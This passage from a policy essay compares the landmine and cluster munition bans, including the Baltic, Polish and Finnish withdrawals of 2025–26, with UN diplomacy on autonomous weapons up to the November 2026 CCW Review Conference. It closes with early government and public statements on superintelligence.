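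Public opposition to superintelligence is probably closer to American opinion of the TPNW, which formed quickly about an unfamiliar proposal, than to Japanese opposition to nuclear weapons, which grew out of two destroyed cities and decades of survivors' testimony. People have not learned to fear superintelligence from any comparable disaster. If so, the argument that a country must build it before its rivals do could shift opinion more than it would in the Japanese case, and a campaign would need to prepare its answer before relying on a favourable poll.

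## Comparable bans: landmines and cluster munitions

Surveys measure opinions of a ban, but only what governments do can show whether it affects states that reject it. The bans on antipersonnel landmines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008) have a longer record than the TPNW. Small and middle powers led both, and the United States, Russia and China joined neither. ICAN's founders modelled their campaign on the landmine ban.

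An antipersonnel mine explodes when a person steps on it or comes close. A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters bomblets over a wide area. Many of the bomblets fail to explode on landing and can kill someone who disturbs them years later.

### The Ottawa and Oslo processes

In the mid-1990s, states were discussing landmines under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the Geneva forum where they now discuss autonomous weapons. The CCW works by consensus, and the states that used mines most would accept only modest limits, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). In October 1996, Canada hosted a conference in Ottawa for 50 states and 24 observers. Its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, closed the meeting by inviting governments to return in 14 months to sign a treaty they had not yet negotiated.

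States that wanted a ban wrote the Mine Ban Treaty outside the UN, together with the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL), and 122 of them signed it in December 1997. The same number voted for the TPNW 20 years later, but every signatory of the mine ban eventually ratified it. The treaty took effect in March 1999 and gives each party four years to destroy its stocks and ten to clear its minefields.

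The Oslo process followed the same course. Israel fired large numbers of cluster munitions into southern Lebanon in 2006, and states in the CCW again could not agree to negotiate a ban. Norway's foreign minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, who would later talk of outlawing nuclear weapons without consensus, invited interested governments to Oslo in February 2007. There, 46 of them promised to finish a treaty by the end of 2008. Governments adopted the text in Dublin in May 2008 and signed it in Oslo that December. The Cluster Munition Coalition, which campaign groups had launched in 2003 according to ICBL-CMC's *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025* (2025), played the same part as the ICBL had in Ottawa.

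### Effects on states that stayed outside

Supporters of the TPNW rely on Adam Bower's finding that the mine ban changed the conduct of great powers that never joined it. In *Norms Without the Great Powers*, Bower explains that a treaty is part of a wider social system, which puts pressure on members and non-members alike. E-International Relations' *Review* of his later book adds that some non-members adopted part of the ban and said they would eventually support a complete ban.

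American policy gives him his best evidence, though not all of it fits. The United States stopped exporting antipersonnel mines in October 1992, five years before the treaty existed, so the treaty cannot have caused that decision. The policy that the Biden administration announced in June 2022 is stronger evidence. ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) reports that it promised the United States would "not assist, encourage, or induce anyone" to do what the Ottawa treaty prohibits, except on the Korean Peninsula. That was the one place where American planners thought they might need the mines to defend an ally. The United States had refused to join the treaty for 25 years, yet its new policy copied the treaty's assistance clause almost word for word.

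The policy also depended on who was president. Barack Obama had set similar limits in 2014, and Donald Trump lifted them in 2020.

Production fell too. More than 50 countries once made antipersonnel mines. By 2025 the campaign listed 12 possible producers, and only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea seemed to be actively making or developing them. The United States was not on the list. Trade had also become rare. Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Landmine Monitor 2025 Major Findings* (2025) mentions only two American deliveries and an Iranian offer to export mines. The campaigners who compiled these figures support the ban, but they have no obvious reason to understate production, since new producers help them show that the problem is urgent.

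The evidence on companies is thinner. Israel announced in 2020 that its last known maker of cluster munitions had stopped, according to The National's *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026). But in September 2025, Israel signed a three-year contract to make them for the United States. Handicap International's *Streubomben Monitor 2026* (2026) found no sign of new production inside the United States, but found signs that some is planned. Israel's exit lasted only until the next large order, which suggests that demand influenced the industry more than stigma did.

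The two bans also affected use, though unevenly. Global Rift reports that even the major holdouts largely avoided antipersonnel mines for years. But Myanmar's army has laid them every year since the campaign began its annual reports in 1999, and Russia has used them extensively in Ukraine. Restraint was therefore most common among governments not fighting a war in which mines would help them.

### American deliveries to Ukraine

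The United States began sending cluster munitions to Ukraine in July 2023. President Biden said it did so because the Ukrainians were running out of ammunition. The United States had made at least seven such transfers by October 2024, according to Particle.news' *New Monitor Report Finds Over 1,200 Civilian Casualties From Cluster Munitions*.

The United States followed with antipersonnel mines on 20 November and 2 December 2024. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin said that Russian infantry were now leading attacks on foot and that Ukraine needed something to slow them down. The deliveries, made while Ukraine was losing ground, broke the administration's 2022 promise and apparently ended a 32-year export moratorium.

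Ukraine may receive more cluster munitions. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster munitions ban treaty under pressure* (2026) reports that the United States and Türkiye have recently disclosed plans to send them.

### The withdrawals

On 6 March 2025 Lithuania became the first state to leave the cluster munitions convention, according to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Major Findings Cluster Munition Monitor 2025* (2025). Its government argued that a country threatened by Russia could not give up any means of defence. Twelve days later the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the mine ban as well. They said that military threats to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had increased significantly, and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". On 1 April Finland announced that it also planned to leave the mine ban.

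| Country | Left the mine ban on | What its armed forces had said before | Plans to make mines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 27 December 2025 | December 2024: no current need to withdraw | None announced by late 2025 |
| Latvia | 27 December 2025 | January 2024: withdrawal not advisable | None announced by late 2025 |
| Lithuania | 27 December 2025 | No published assessment cited | Yes |
| Finland | 10 January 2026 | June 2022: mines not a critical capability | Yes |
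| Poland | 20 February 2026 | No published assessment cited | Yes |

ICBL-CMC collected earlier statements by soldiers that make the decisions to withdraw hard to explain by military need alone. Almost two years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Latvia's commander said that other weapons could do the same job better, and that mines were "just a small reinforcing element" of a barrier and would not stop armoured units. Finland's prime minister conceded when he announced his country's withdrawal that it faced no immediate military threat.

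In early 2025, the politics of the threat probably changed more than the usefulness of the weapon. European governments had begun to doubt that the United States would defend them, and leaving the landmine treaty was a quick way to show voters and Moscow that they were preparing for war. The treaty's rules also gave them a reason to hurry. A withdrawal takes effect after six months, but if the country is at war by then, it must wait until the war ends. A government that might want mines in a future war therefore has to leave while it is still at peace. The TPNW has a similar rule with a longer notice period.

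Ukraine did not leave the mine ban in time and could no longer lawfully withdraw, so in July 2025 it told the UN that it was suspending the treaty until the war ended. Its draft law relied on a rule that lets a state set some treaties aside after a "fundamental change of circumstances". Ukraine said it had joined the ban relying on the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, in which Russia, Britain and the United States promised not to use force against it. ICBL-CMC replies that the ban applies in war as well as peace and has no provision for suspension. Austria, France, Norway, Britain and others sent the UN objections or similar notices, according to Responsible Statecraft. Ukraine has nevertheless used antipersonnel mines, according to the campaign's 2026 report.

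These exits are a serious problem for the theory of stigma, because the five countries had accepted the standard. They attended the treaty's meetings, voted for the annual UN resolution promoting it and condemned Russia for using mines. In Goffman's terms, they had been among the "normals" for years and shared their beliefs. The UN secretary-general, the African Group, at least 22 treaty members and the International Committee of the Red Cross expressed deep concern about the exits, and more than 80,000 Europeans signed a petition, but none of the five changed course. Still, ICBL-CMC calls the public reaction from other members relatively muted, and no government seems to have deprived the five of anything they valued for leaving.

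In a Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor (2025) press release, Tamar Gabelnick, director of the Cluster Munition Coalition, blamed Lithuania's first exit for weakening the mine ban and warned of a "domino effect". The order of events fits her account, but fear of Russia could have led to both decisions without one causing the other. So far the withdrawals have not spread beyond Russia's neighbourhood. The five states also gave notice and waited when they could have stockpiled mines in secret, so the law still shaped how they acted, even though it did not stop them.

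ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that 162 countries were bound by the mine ban by late 2026. Five countries had left and Lebanon had joined, so the total was only four lower than in 2025. Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* calls the departures the largest number from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. All five countries belong to both the EU and NATO. Membership in the ban fell from all 27 EU members to 22, and from 31 of NATO's 32 members to 26. The cluster munitions convention has 112 parties, one more than a year earlier, since Vanuatu joined in September 2025. Human Rights Watch knows of no confirmed use by any party since states adopted the convention in 2008.

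### How the three weapons differ

| | Antipersonnel mines | Cluster munitions | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military value | Slow down infantry and protect other barriers | Hit troops and guns spread over a wide area | Threaten an enemy with destruction |
| Substitutes | Anti-vehicle mines, artillery, drones, sensors | Ordinary shells and guided weapons, if there are enough | None that their owners accept |
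| Visible victims | At least 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, including by other explosive remnants | At least 1,063 in 2025 | Survivors of Hiroshima, Nagasaki and nuclear tests |
| Producers | 12 possible, 4 apparently active | Evidence of production in 9 countries in 2025–26 | 9 nuclear-armed states |
| Role in alliances | Small; nearly all of NATO joined the ban | Moderate; the ban lets members fight beside users | Central to NATO and to American alliances in Asia |
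| Parties to the ban, late 2026 | 162 | 112 | 75 |

Military value and alliances explain most of the difference. An army that gave up mines could hold the same ground by other means, with little effect on its allies. Finland's forces said in 2022 that they had adapted their operations to the existing restrictions. A nuclear-armed government has no comparable substitute for its nuclear threat, and a state under an ally's nuclear umbrella that rejects the weapon also rejects part of the protection it has been promised. Cluster munitions fall between mines and nuclear weapons in military usefulness, and their ban has had an intermediate result. It has fewer members than the mine ban, and it was the first of the three bans to lose a party and the first whose prohibited weapons the United States sent to Ukraine.

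The number of countries that own a weapon also affects how well a ban can stigmatize it. Dozens of countries owned landmines, and 94 members of the mine ban have destroyed more than 55 million between them. Each government that did so made the remaining owners look more unusual. Only nine states have nuclear weapons and none has joined the TPNW, so the treaty's members have no arsenals to destroy and cannot set the same example.

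Victims seem to have helped more in getting the treaties written than in keeping states in them. A farmer who has lost a leg is easy to photograph, new casualties occur every day, and about 84 per cent of those recorded in 2025 were civilians. Yet casualties were already rising when the five European states left, and the total for 2025 was the highest since 2020. Nuclear survivors in Japan have also won enormous public sympathy without changing their government's policy.

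Three weapons are too few to separate these causes properly, since the most useful weapon is also the one that alliances depend on. The withdrawals help because they allow a comparison of the same weapon over time. Between 2022 and 2025, the governments came to feel less safe and began to see mines, which their own officers had called unnecessary, as worth having. Mines did not become more effective in that period, and NATO did not come to depend on them.

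That also complicates the reply that people could in principle come to value nuclear weapons less, which supporters of the nuclear ban could make. Sauer and Reveraert cite Anne Harrington's argument that nuclear weapons are powerful "because we treat them as powerful". Mines lost value in roughly this way, as armies that gave them up learned to manage without them. But that change reversed within a few months, even though mines had never been any country's last line of defence.

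The landmine record therefore supports Bower's argument only on the condition that a state outside the treaty can do without the weapon. Weaker states can then restrain it through stigma, but their influence shrinks once it feels threatened. Bower calls mines a hard case because major military powers opposed the ban, but they are an easy case compared with nuclear weapons. Nuclear-armed governments say that they are constantly threatened and that their arsenals keep them safe.

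## A second trial: Austria, Costa Rica and Mexico on autonomous weapons

Austria, Costa Rica and Mexico all helped make the TPNW, and they have since tried much of the same method on weapons that choose their own targets. This is the closest test so far of whether the method would work on AI, because the weapons depend on software and the United States, China and Russia are developing them, while most of the states asking for rules are not.

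### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon identifies, selects and engages targets without human intervention, according to the UN definition cited in Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Someone switches it on, perhaps hours beforehand, and its sensors and software then determine what it hits, whereas a soldier who fires an ordinary guided missile has already picked the target. Such weapons have existed for years, as Human Rights Watch (2024) points out, but armies limited where, for how long and against what the weapons operated. Guns that defend ships against incoming missiles are the usual example.

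Governments have never agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons, and the definition decides whose arsenals a treaty would affect. China has told the CCW that a weapon is "unacceptable" if it is lethal, works without any human involvement, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately and evolves by learning on its own. Few armies would want a weapon they could not stop, so a ban based on this definition would require China to give up almost nothing. A broad definition might cover a cheap drone that steers itself for the last few hundred metres after jamming cuts off its pilot.

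Most supporters of a treaty want two tiers of rules. The first, as Human Rights Watch describes it, would ban systems that by their nature operate without "meaningful human control" and systems that target people. The second would regulate all other autonomous weapons so that people keep such control. The phrase "meaningful human control" is popular partly because it is vague. Governments disagree, for example, about whether an operator who has three seconds to approve a target chosen by a computer has meaningful control.

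### A decade of consensus talks

The CCW's members began discussing these weapons in Geneva in May 2014. In 1995 they had agreed by consensus to ban lasers designed to blind people, before armies had come to depend on them. But autonomous weapons interest the major military powers much more, and Human Rights Watch reports that India, Israel, Russia and the United States repeatedly blocked proposals to negotiate a binding treaty.

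The main legal argument against a treaty is that the laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. Those laws require an attacker to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to call off an attack that would do excessive harm to civilians, so a commander who launches a machine that cannot do this is breaking the law. Supporters answer that the rules assume a person is making these judgements at the time. If software makes an unpredictable mistake, a court may find that the commander did not intend it and that the programmer could not have foreseen it. This leaves a gap in accountability, though better enforcement of existing law might fill some of it.

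In 2023 the CCW's members told a group of government experts to work out "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The Dutch chair produced a "rolling text" and revised it after each round of talks. In September 2025, Brazil declared on behalf of 42 countries that the text was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 states agreed, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), but they still needed the consent of every other member.

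### From Belén to New York

Costa Rica was the first to act outside the CCW. In February 2023 it invited Latin American and Caribbean governments to a conference in Belén, near San José, on the social and humanitarian impact of autonomous weapons. No major military power had a veto at the conference, and more than 30 of the governments endorsed the Belén communiqué, which called for urgent negotiation of a legally binding instrument with both prohibitions and regulations. Caribbean and West African governments issued similar regional declarations over the next 14 months.

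Austria then took the issue to the UN General Assembly, with Costa Rica and Mexico among the co-sponsors of its resolution. Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023) describes the resolution as the first on autonomous weapons adopted there. The Assembly asked Secretary-General António Guterres to collect governments' views in a report, and it put the subject on its own agenda for the following year. A month earlier, Guterres and the president of the ICRC had jointly called for a binding treaty by 2026.

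In April 2024 Austria held a conference in Vienna called "Humanity at the Crossroads", which drew delegates from more than 140 states. Its foreign minister, Alexander Schallenberg, said the present generation faced its "Oppenheimer moment", a reference to the physicist who led the building of the first atomic bomb. Austria published the conclusions as the chair's own summary, so it did not need other delegations to agree on a text.

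Guterres's report came out that August, with submissions from more than 70 countries. In December the Assembly agreed to hold two days of informal consultations in New York, where states could discuss ethics, human rights and the spread of the weapons as well as the laws of war. In May 2025, 96 states attended. The consultations were also open to countries outside the CCW, which has only 128 members.

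The next resolution did not continue them. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) complained that the Assembly merely encouraged "further exchanges", without saying where or in what form. The resolution also asked the CCW to finish its draft "with a view to future negotiations". After three years of working through the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, the sponsors had returned the main decision to the CCW, where any member can block it.

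The votes appear below in the order for, against and abstained.

| Year | First Committee | General Assembly | States voting against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | In committee: Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | In the Assembly: Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | In the Assembly: Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

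CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons* lists the resolution's opponents in 2023. Human Rights Watch lists those in 2024, and the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists those in 2025. The resolution won 163 votes in the First Committee in 2026, seven more than the year before, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

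These majorities are much larger than those for the nuclear ban. When the Assembly voted on both subjects on the same day in 2025, the TPNW resolution got 119 votes in favour and 45 against. Germany or Japan can condemn autonomous weapons without rejecting the American nuclear umbrella. But the resolutions on autonomous weapons also asked for much less. In 2016 the Assembly voted to negotiate a nuclear ban the following year, whereas it has never voted to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons.

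American allies have become less enthusiastic about sponsoring the resolutions. Fifteen NATO members, including Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, sponsored the 2023 resolution. Only Belgium, Croatia and Norway sponsored the 2024 resolution, and only Belgium sponsored the one in 2025. Most of the others kept voting in favour, so this is only a mild sign of weakening support, but governments that stop sponsoring a modest resolution seem unlikely to lead a breakaway treaty.

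### How far they followed the nuclear method

The sponsors have copied most of the early steps of the nuclear campaign but few of the later ones.

| Step in the nuclear campaign | Equivalent for autonomous weapons | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the harm to people | Belén conference on social and humanitarian impact | Done |
| Win the owners' assent to a mild statement | CCW principles of 2019, which keep humans responsible for the use of weapons | Done |
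| Meet outside the usual forums | Belén, Vienna and other regional conferences | Done |
| Identify a legal gap and collect pledges | Belén communiqué and joint statements by 42 and then over 70 states | Partly done; no single pledge for all states |
| Build one coalition with a neutral partner | Stop Killer Robots and the ICRC | Done |
| Move to a forum that decides by majority | Assembly resolutions and the New York consultations | Begun, without a mandate to negotiate |
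| Write a short, simple ban | The two-tier draft in the CCW | Not attempted |
| Set an early deadline and vote | Guterres's deadline of 2026 | Missed |

Many of the people and organizations behind the nuclear ban also work on autonomous weapons. Beatrice Fihn, who led ICAN when it won the ban, founded Lex International, which campaigns for law on autonomous weapons. Alexander Kmentt, one of Austria's chief diplomats in the humanitarian initiative, also led Austria's work on these weapons. Human Rights Watch, PAX and Article 36 helped found Stop Killer Robots, which now has more than 250 member groups in 70 countries.

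They reused much of the language, including "legally binding instrument", the UN's term for the nuclear ban while states were negotiating it. The nuclear campaigners had asked for a forum "open to all and blockable by none", and Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) asks for one "accessible to all and blockable by none". The newer campaign added "digital dehumanisation", its phrase for reducing people to data that a machine can act on.

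The sponsors stopped short of a negotiating mandate partly because they wanted to keep the military powers involved. Stop Killer Robots says a few highly militarized states had the 2024 text narrowed, and Human Rights Watch singles out the United States for vigorously opposing negotiations. None of these states could have stopped a majority in the General Assembly from voting for negotiations. The sponsors evidently preferred a weak resolution with broad support to a strong one that might have split their coalition, and they worded each text to support the CCW's work.

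### Where the comparison breaks down

The nuclear campaign began with survivors who could describe what one bomb had done to a city. The campaign against autonomous weapons launched in 2013, before it had any known victims to present. Even now, a person wounded by a drone usually cannot tell whether a pilot or a computer chose to attack. The weapon used is obvious after a nuclear explosion, but the only evidence that a computer made the decision to attack may be in the attacker's software records.

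The weapons also spread while diplomats were talking. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that drones have made tanks and helicopters largely obsolete at the front in Ukraine, and quotes the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, as saying they cause most of the casualties there. But most of these drones have human pilots. In *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (Associated Press, 2026), activists say that drones able to strike on their own have appeared in some places but are not yet in wide use.

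In the Gaza war, campaigners have objected mainly to software that helps Israeli forces find targets. Such software falls outside the usual definition of an autonomous weapon if an officer approves each strike, even hastily. The treaty that campaigners want may therefore not cover the cases that cause the most public anger. Campaigners could widen the draft to include targeting software, but it would then cover systems that many more armies already rely on.

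A two-tier treaty fits the technology better than a total ban, since few people object to a ship's gun shooting down a missile. But it is harder to use to stigmatize governments. A government either has nuclear weapons or does not, whereas under a two-tier treaty the same drone could be lawful with one software setting and unlawful with another. A government could say that it always used the lawful setting, and inspectors would find this hard to check from the outside. Drafting the treaty also requires technical detail about sensors, target types and operators, much of which is held by the armies it would restrain.

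### The great powers and the military AI summits

Russia has been the most consistent opponent, voting against all three resolutions in the table. In 2023, one of its diplomats said of other countries' interest in human control, "For the Russian Federation, the priorities are somewhat different" (quoted in Hiebert, 2026, *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*).

China abstained each time. In 2018 it called for a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons but not on developing them, and it defined these weapons so narrowly that the ban would not cover most of its own projects. Hiebert cites a Georgetown University analysis of thousands of Chinese military procurement requests since 2022 that found prototypes of AI that can pilot combat vehicles and can identify and strike targets on land, at sea and in space. By taking this position, China can appear sympathetic to the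 developing countries that want a treaty, and it does not have to give up any weapon it is known to want.

The United States did not oppose or abstain on the first two resolutions, but it worked to limit their content. It voted against the third in 2025, when it also began opposing many more UN disarmament texts. Hegseth had promised "maximum lethality, not tepid legality". In January 2026 he ordered the removal of bureaucratic barriers to military AI, including agents that would help carry out attacks.

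People inside the United States shared some of the campaigners' concerns. In an early test of how much their objections count, the government penalized a company that acted on such concerns and quickly found another supplier. Hiebert reports that Anthropic refused to license its models for fully autonomous lethal weapons, at least until it could ensure that they would not hit civilians or friendly troops. On 27 February 2026 the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, which barred it from business with military contractors. OpenAI made a replacement deal the same day, though it limited its models to cloud use so that nobody could build them directly into weapons. The head of OpenAI's robotics team resigned in protest.

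Votes on a mild text can easily change in either direction, and India went the other way. It opposed the 2023 resolution and abstained in the Assembly in 2024, but did neither in 2025. Several states near Russia, including Ukraine, Estonia and Lithuania, also abstained in 2024 but not in 2025.

Governments also discuss these issues at the REAIM summits on responsible military AI, where they sign statements with no legal force. China endorsed the first statement, in The Hague in 2023. More than 60 countries, including the United States, signed the second, in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 participating countries signed. Hiebert lists China, Israel, Russia and the United States among those that refused. The 2026 statement built on the earlier ones and drew on an expert report that recommended keeping humans responsible for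 military AI throughout its life and barring AI from authorizing nuclear strikes.

France and Britain have been more cooperative, except when their own nuclear forces were involved. Neither opposed the 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons. But on the same day, according to the United Nations, both voted against a text demanding human control over nuclear command systems that include AI. That text passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions.

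### The Review Conference of November 2026

The expert group's mandate ended in 2026, so the CCW's Review Conference in Geneva that November had to decide what came next. On 23 September, Austria, Mexico and four other governments held a forum in New York with the ICRC, the UN human rights office and others. Austria's foreign minister, Beate Meinl-Reisinger, said there that the conference "must now decide to begin negotiations", according to Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026).

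Seven states formally proposed negotiations: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. Costa Rica, which had started the regional diplomacy, was not among them. Midway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to Jurist.

When the meeting opened on 16 November, Russia objected to the European Union's speaking rights and blocked the agenda, so delegates spent the week in informal sessions. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes how the two countries weakened the proposal. He writes for Lex International, which wants a treaty, and he bases part of his account on what delegates said in the corridors, but other reports agree on the outcome.

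A clear majority had at first backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. By Thursday evening, opponents had put alternatives beside every important term, such as "consider and formulate" for "negotiate". On Friday the text briefly called for a "framework protocol", a term nobody could explain. The majority then gave up the presumption that the result would be binding. At about two on Saturday morning, the draft still called for states to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly rejected those words, and they had been removed by half past three.

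Under the final text, the expert group must "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" during 2027 and 2028. States will decide afterwards whether to make it binding, and any member can block that decision too. Løvold blames both Russia and the United States. Russia made the last objections, while the United States argued for voluntary norms and helped weaken the earlier drafts. The United States had little need to block the final wording itself once Russia was prepared to do so. The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* also names Israel as an opponent.

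Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said people could see the glass as half full or half empty. The optimistic view has some merit, because states had never before agreed in the CCW to produce an instrument on autonomous weapons. But the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate, and Fihn told the Associated Press that the decision meant "pushing the can down the road for two more years". On 24 November, Guterres told the Security Council that binding negotiations were still urgent, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He leaves office at the end of the year, so the campaign will lose a prominent ally.

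### Leave the CCW or wait?

The seven states do not appear to have announced a treaty process outside the CCW. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen that the states most committed to binding rules are increasingly prepared to negotiate elsewhere. He expects the choice to depend on what the 2027 and 2028 talks produce and whether the majority has the political will to leave.

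Some want to leave the CCW now because Russia can use the same veto in 2028, after armies have had two more years to buy the weapons and train with them. States banned landmines and cluster munitions only after giving up on the CCW. Supporters of a treaty could follow either of those precedents or ask the Assembly to call a conference. They already have a draft that took years to write, so they could move faster than the nuclear negotiators did.

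Waiting has some advantages. A state that dislikes confronting Washington can tell its allies that it made every effort to reach consensus. A failure in 2028 could also push the majority towards a treaty of its own, as the failure of the 2015 NPT conference did. But the experts may make just enough progress to justify another extension, and the CCW's members have already extended the talks several times.

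Critics of leaving argue that a treaty without the main makers would achieve little, because most of its parties could not build the weapons anyway, while China, Russia and the United States would carry on building them. Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Hiebert, warns that negotiations may become "increasingly disconnected from on-the-ground realities". Without the military powers' technical knowledge, negotiators might also draft a rule that bans harmless defences or misses dangerous weapons.

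Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons can cite the landmine treaty's effect on states outside it, but armies could do without mines. Drones are becoming more useful each year, and jamming gives both sides in Ukraine a reason to make them more autonomous. Poland and the Baltic states left the landmine treaty so that they could use mines again, even though mines are less useful than drones.

A better reply is that drones are much cheaper and easier to get than nuclear weapons. "These technologies already exist and are becoming more accessible," Nigeria's defence minister, Christopher Musa, told the New York forum. Dozens of countries that will never have a nuclear weapon could soon buy or assemble autonomous drones, so a treaty among them would forbid something they might otherwise do. If it included a clause banning assistance, it could also stop its parties from supplying components or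 testing grounds to others. But Musa added that states need assurance that restraint will not harm their legitimate security interests, and a treaty that their armed neighbours refuse to join would not give them that assurance.

The great powers refused the statement at the summit in Spain even though it had no legal force, which also weakens the case for softening the rules to keep them involved. Hiebert concludes that middle powers should write a code of conduct now and preserve it until the military powers see its value. This would take less effort than a treaty and would not require anyone to leave the CCW, but waiting for the great powers to change their minds puts little pressure on them to do so.

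At the September forum, Meinl-Reisinger said Austria would work "with all states willing to move from deliberation to negotiation". If Austria and its partners act on that before 2028, the first sign would probably be an invitation to a founding conference or an Assembly resolution calling for negotiations instead of another exchange of views.

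## The diplomatic record on superintelligence

Diplomats had been discussing autonomous weapons for more than 12 years when the CCW again postponed its decision, but they have been discussing superintelligence for little more than a year. In that time, states without frontier projects have condemned the developers, asked for safeguards, and asked for a share of the benefits, often in the same speech. Only the condemnation is an attempt to stigmatize. A government that asks for safeguards accepts that the developer may continue under certain conditions, and one that asks for a share of the benefits wants to be the developer's customer or partner.

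### The public appeals of 2025

Private citizens have made stronger demands than governments. In September 2025, while world leaders were in New York for the General Assembly, more than 200 prominent people and 70 organizations launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They asked governments to ban specific uses and behaviours of AI that nearly everyone would consider too dangerous, and to enforce the bans, citing the international agreements on biological weapons and human cloning as precedents. The call's website now lists over 300 prominent supporters, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. It also lists 11 former heads of state and ministers, who could sign without committing a government to anything.

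A month later the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a statement about superintelligence itself. According to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), the signatories wanted to prohibit its development until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". They included Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, and Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist.

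This statement is closer to the TPNW than the red lines are, because its signatories object to anyone making the technology, not just to some of its uses. But the TPNW forbids nuclear weapons "under any circumstances", while these signatories would allow superintelligence once scientists agreed it was safe. An AI company could accept that condition and argue that its own safety research is the quickest way to meet it.

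Some people who work on nuclear disarmament have also called for slowing AI development. In July 2026, the *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* (2026), an appeal on peace and nuclear weapons, asked governments and companies to enable a "coordinated slowdown of frontier AI development".

### What leaders said in New York

The General Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, said that 128 of the 194 delegations in the annual debate in September 2026 had raised AI, up from five delegations four years earlier. More of them mentioned AI than climate change or human rights, 尚 (2026) reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua in *第81届联合国大会一般性辩论闭幕*. In November a UN envoy counted 135 leaders who had raised AI, according to UN News' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). His figure covered the whole week of high-level meetings, which may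 explain the difference.

Neither number measures how many leaders condemned anyone, because a president who wants cheap AI tools for schools counts the same as one who fears human extinction. The speeches are more informative. The table draws on Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) and Borenstein and Peltz's *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be* (2026), an Associated Press report on the Security Council meeting that same week.

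| Speaker | What the speaker said or proposed | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, president of Brazil | A handful of technology companies are promoting "a race with no ethical boundaries" | Condemnation |
| António Guterres, UN secretary-general | "The danger is technology without accountability"; a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight | Safeguards |
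| Jean-Noël Barrot, foreign minister of France | The world must regulate AI, "just as with the atom back then" | Safeguards |
| Ed Miliband, foreign secretary of the United Kingdom | One set of global standards, which Britain will pursue when it chairs the G20 in 2027 | Safeguards |
| Emmanuel Macron, president of France | Independent audits of AI models; computing power and models for every region | Safeguards and a share |
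| Lee Jae Myung, president of South Korea | A global AI hub, to keep AI from deepening inequality | A share |

Lula came closest to condemning a race, but he blamed companies without naming any. He also complained that they were bypassing the UN and its scientific panel on AI, so he was objecting partly to who makes the decisions.

Guterres also told the Security Council that the world "cannot afford a race to the bottom on AI safety", according to Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026). In his last address to the Assembly, he had called for "responsible pacing". Both times he was criticizing haste and carelessness, so a slower and more careful superintelligence project would meet both criticisms.

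Macron acknowledged a global race to build frontier models and said France meant to take part. He can still press for better audits, but he would have trouble shaming Washington or Beijing for a race his own country has entered.

The Future of Life Institute titled its response *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026). The title overstates their position, since most of the leaders had asked for oversight of AI in general. According to Borenstein and Peltz, the American representative, who favoured superintelligence, was one of the few people to use the word in the Security Council.

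### Company chiefs at the Security Council

As president of the Security Council that month, France convened ministers on 23 September to discuss frontier AI. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes this as the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France argued that the subject belonged before the Council because AI makes it easier to get expertise that can be used for cyber, biological or chemical attacks.

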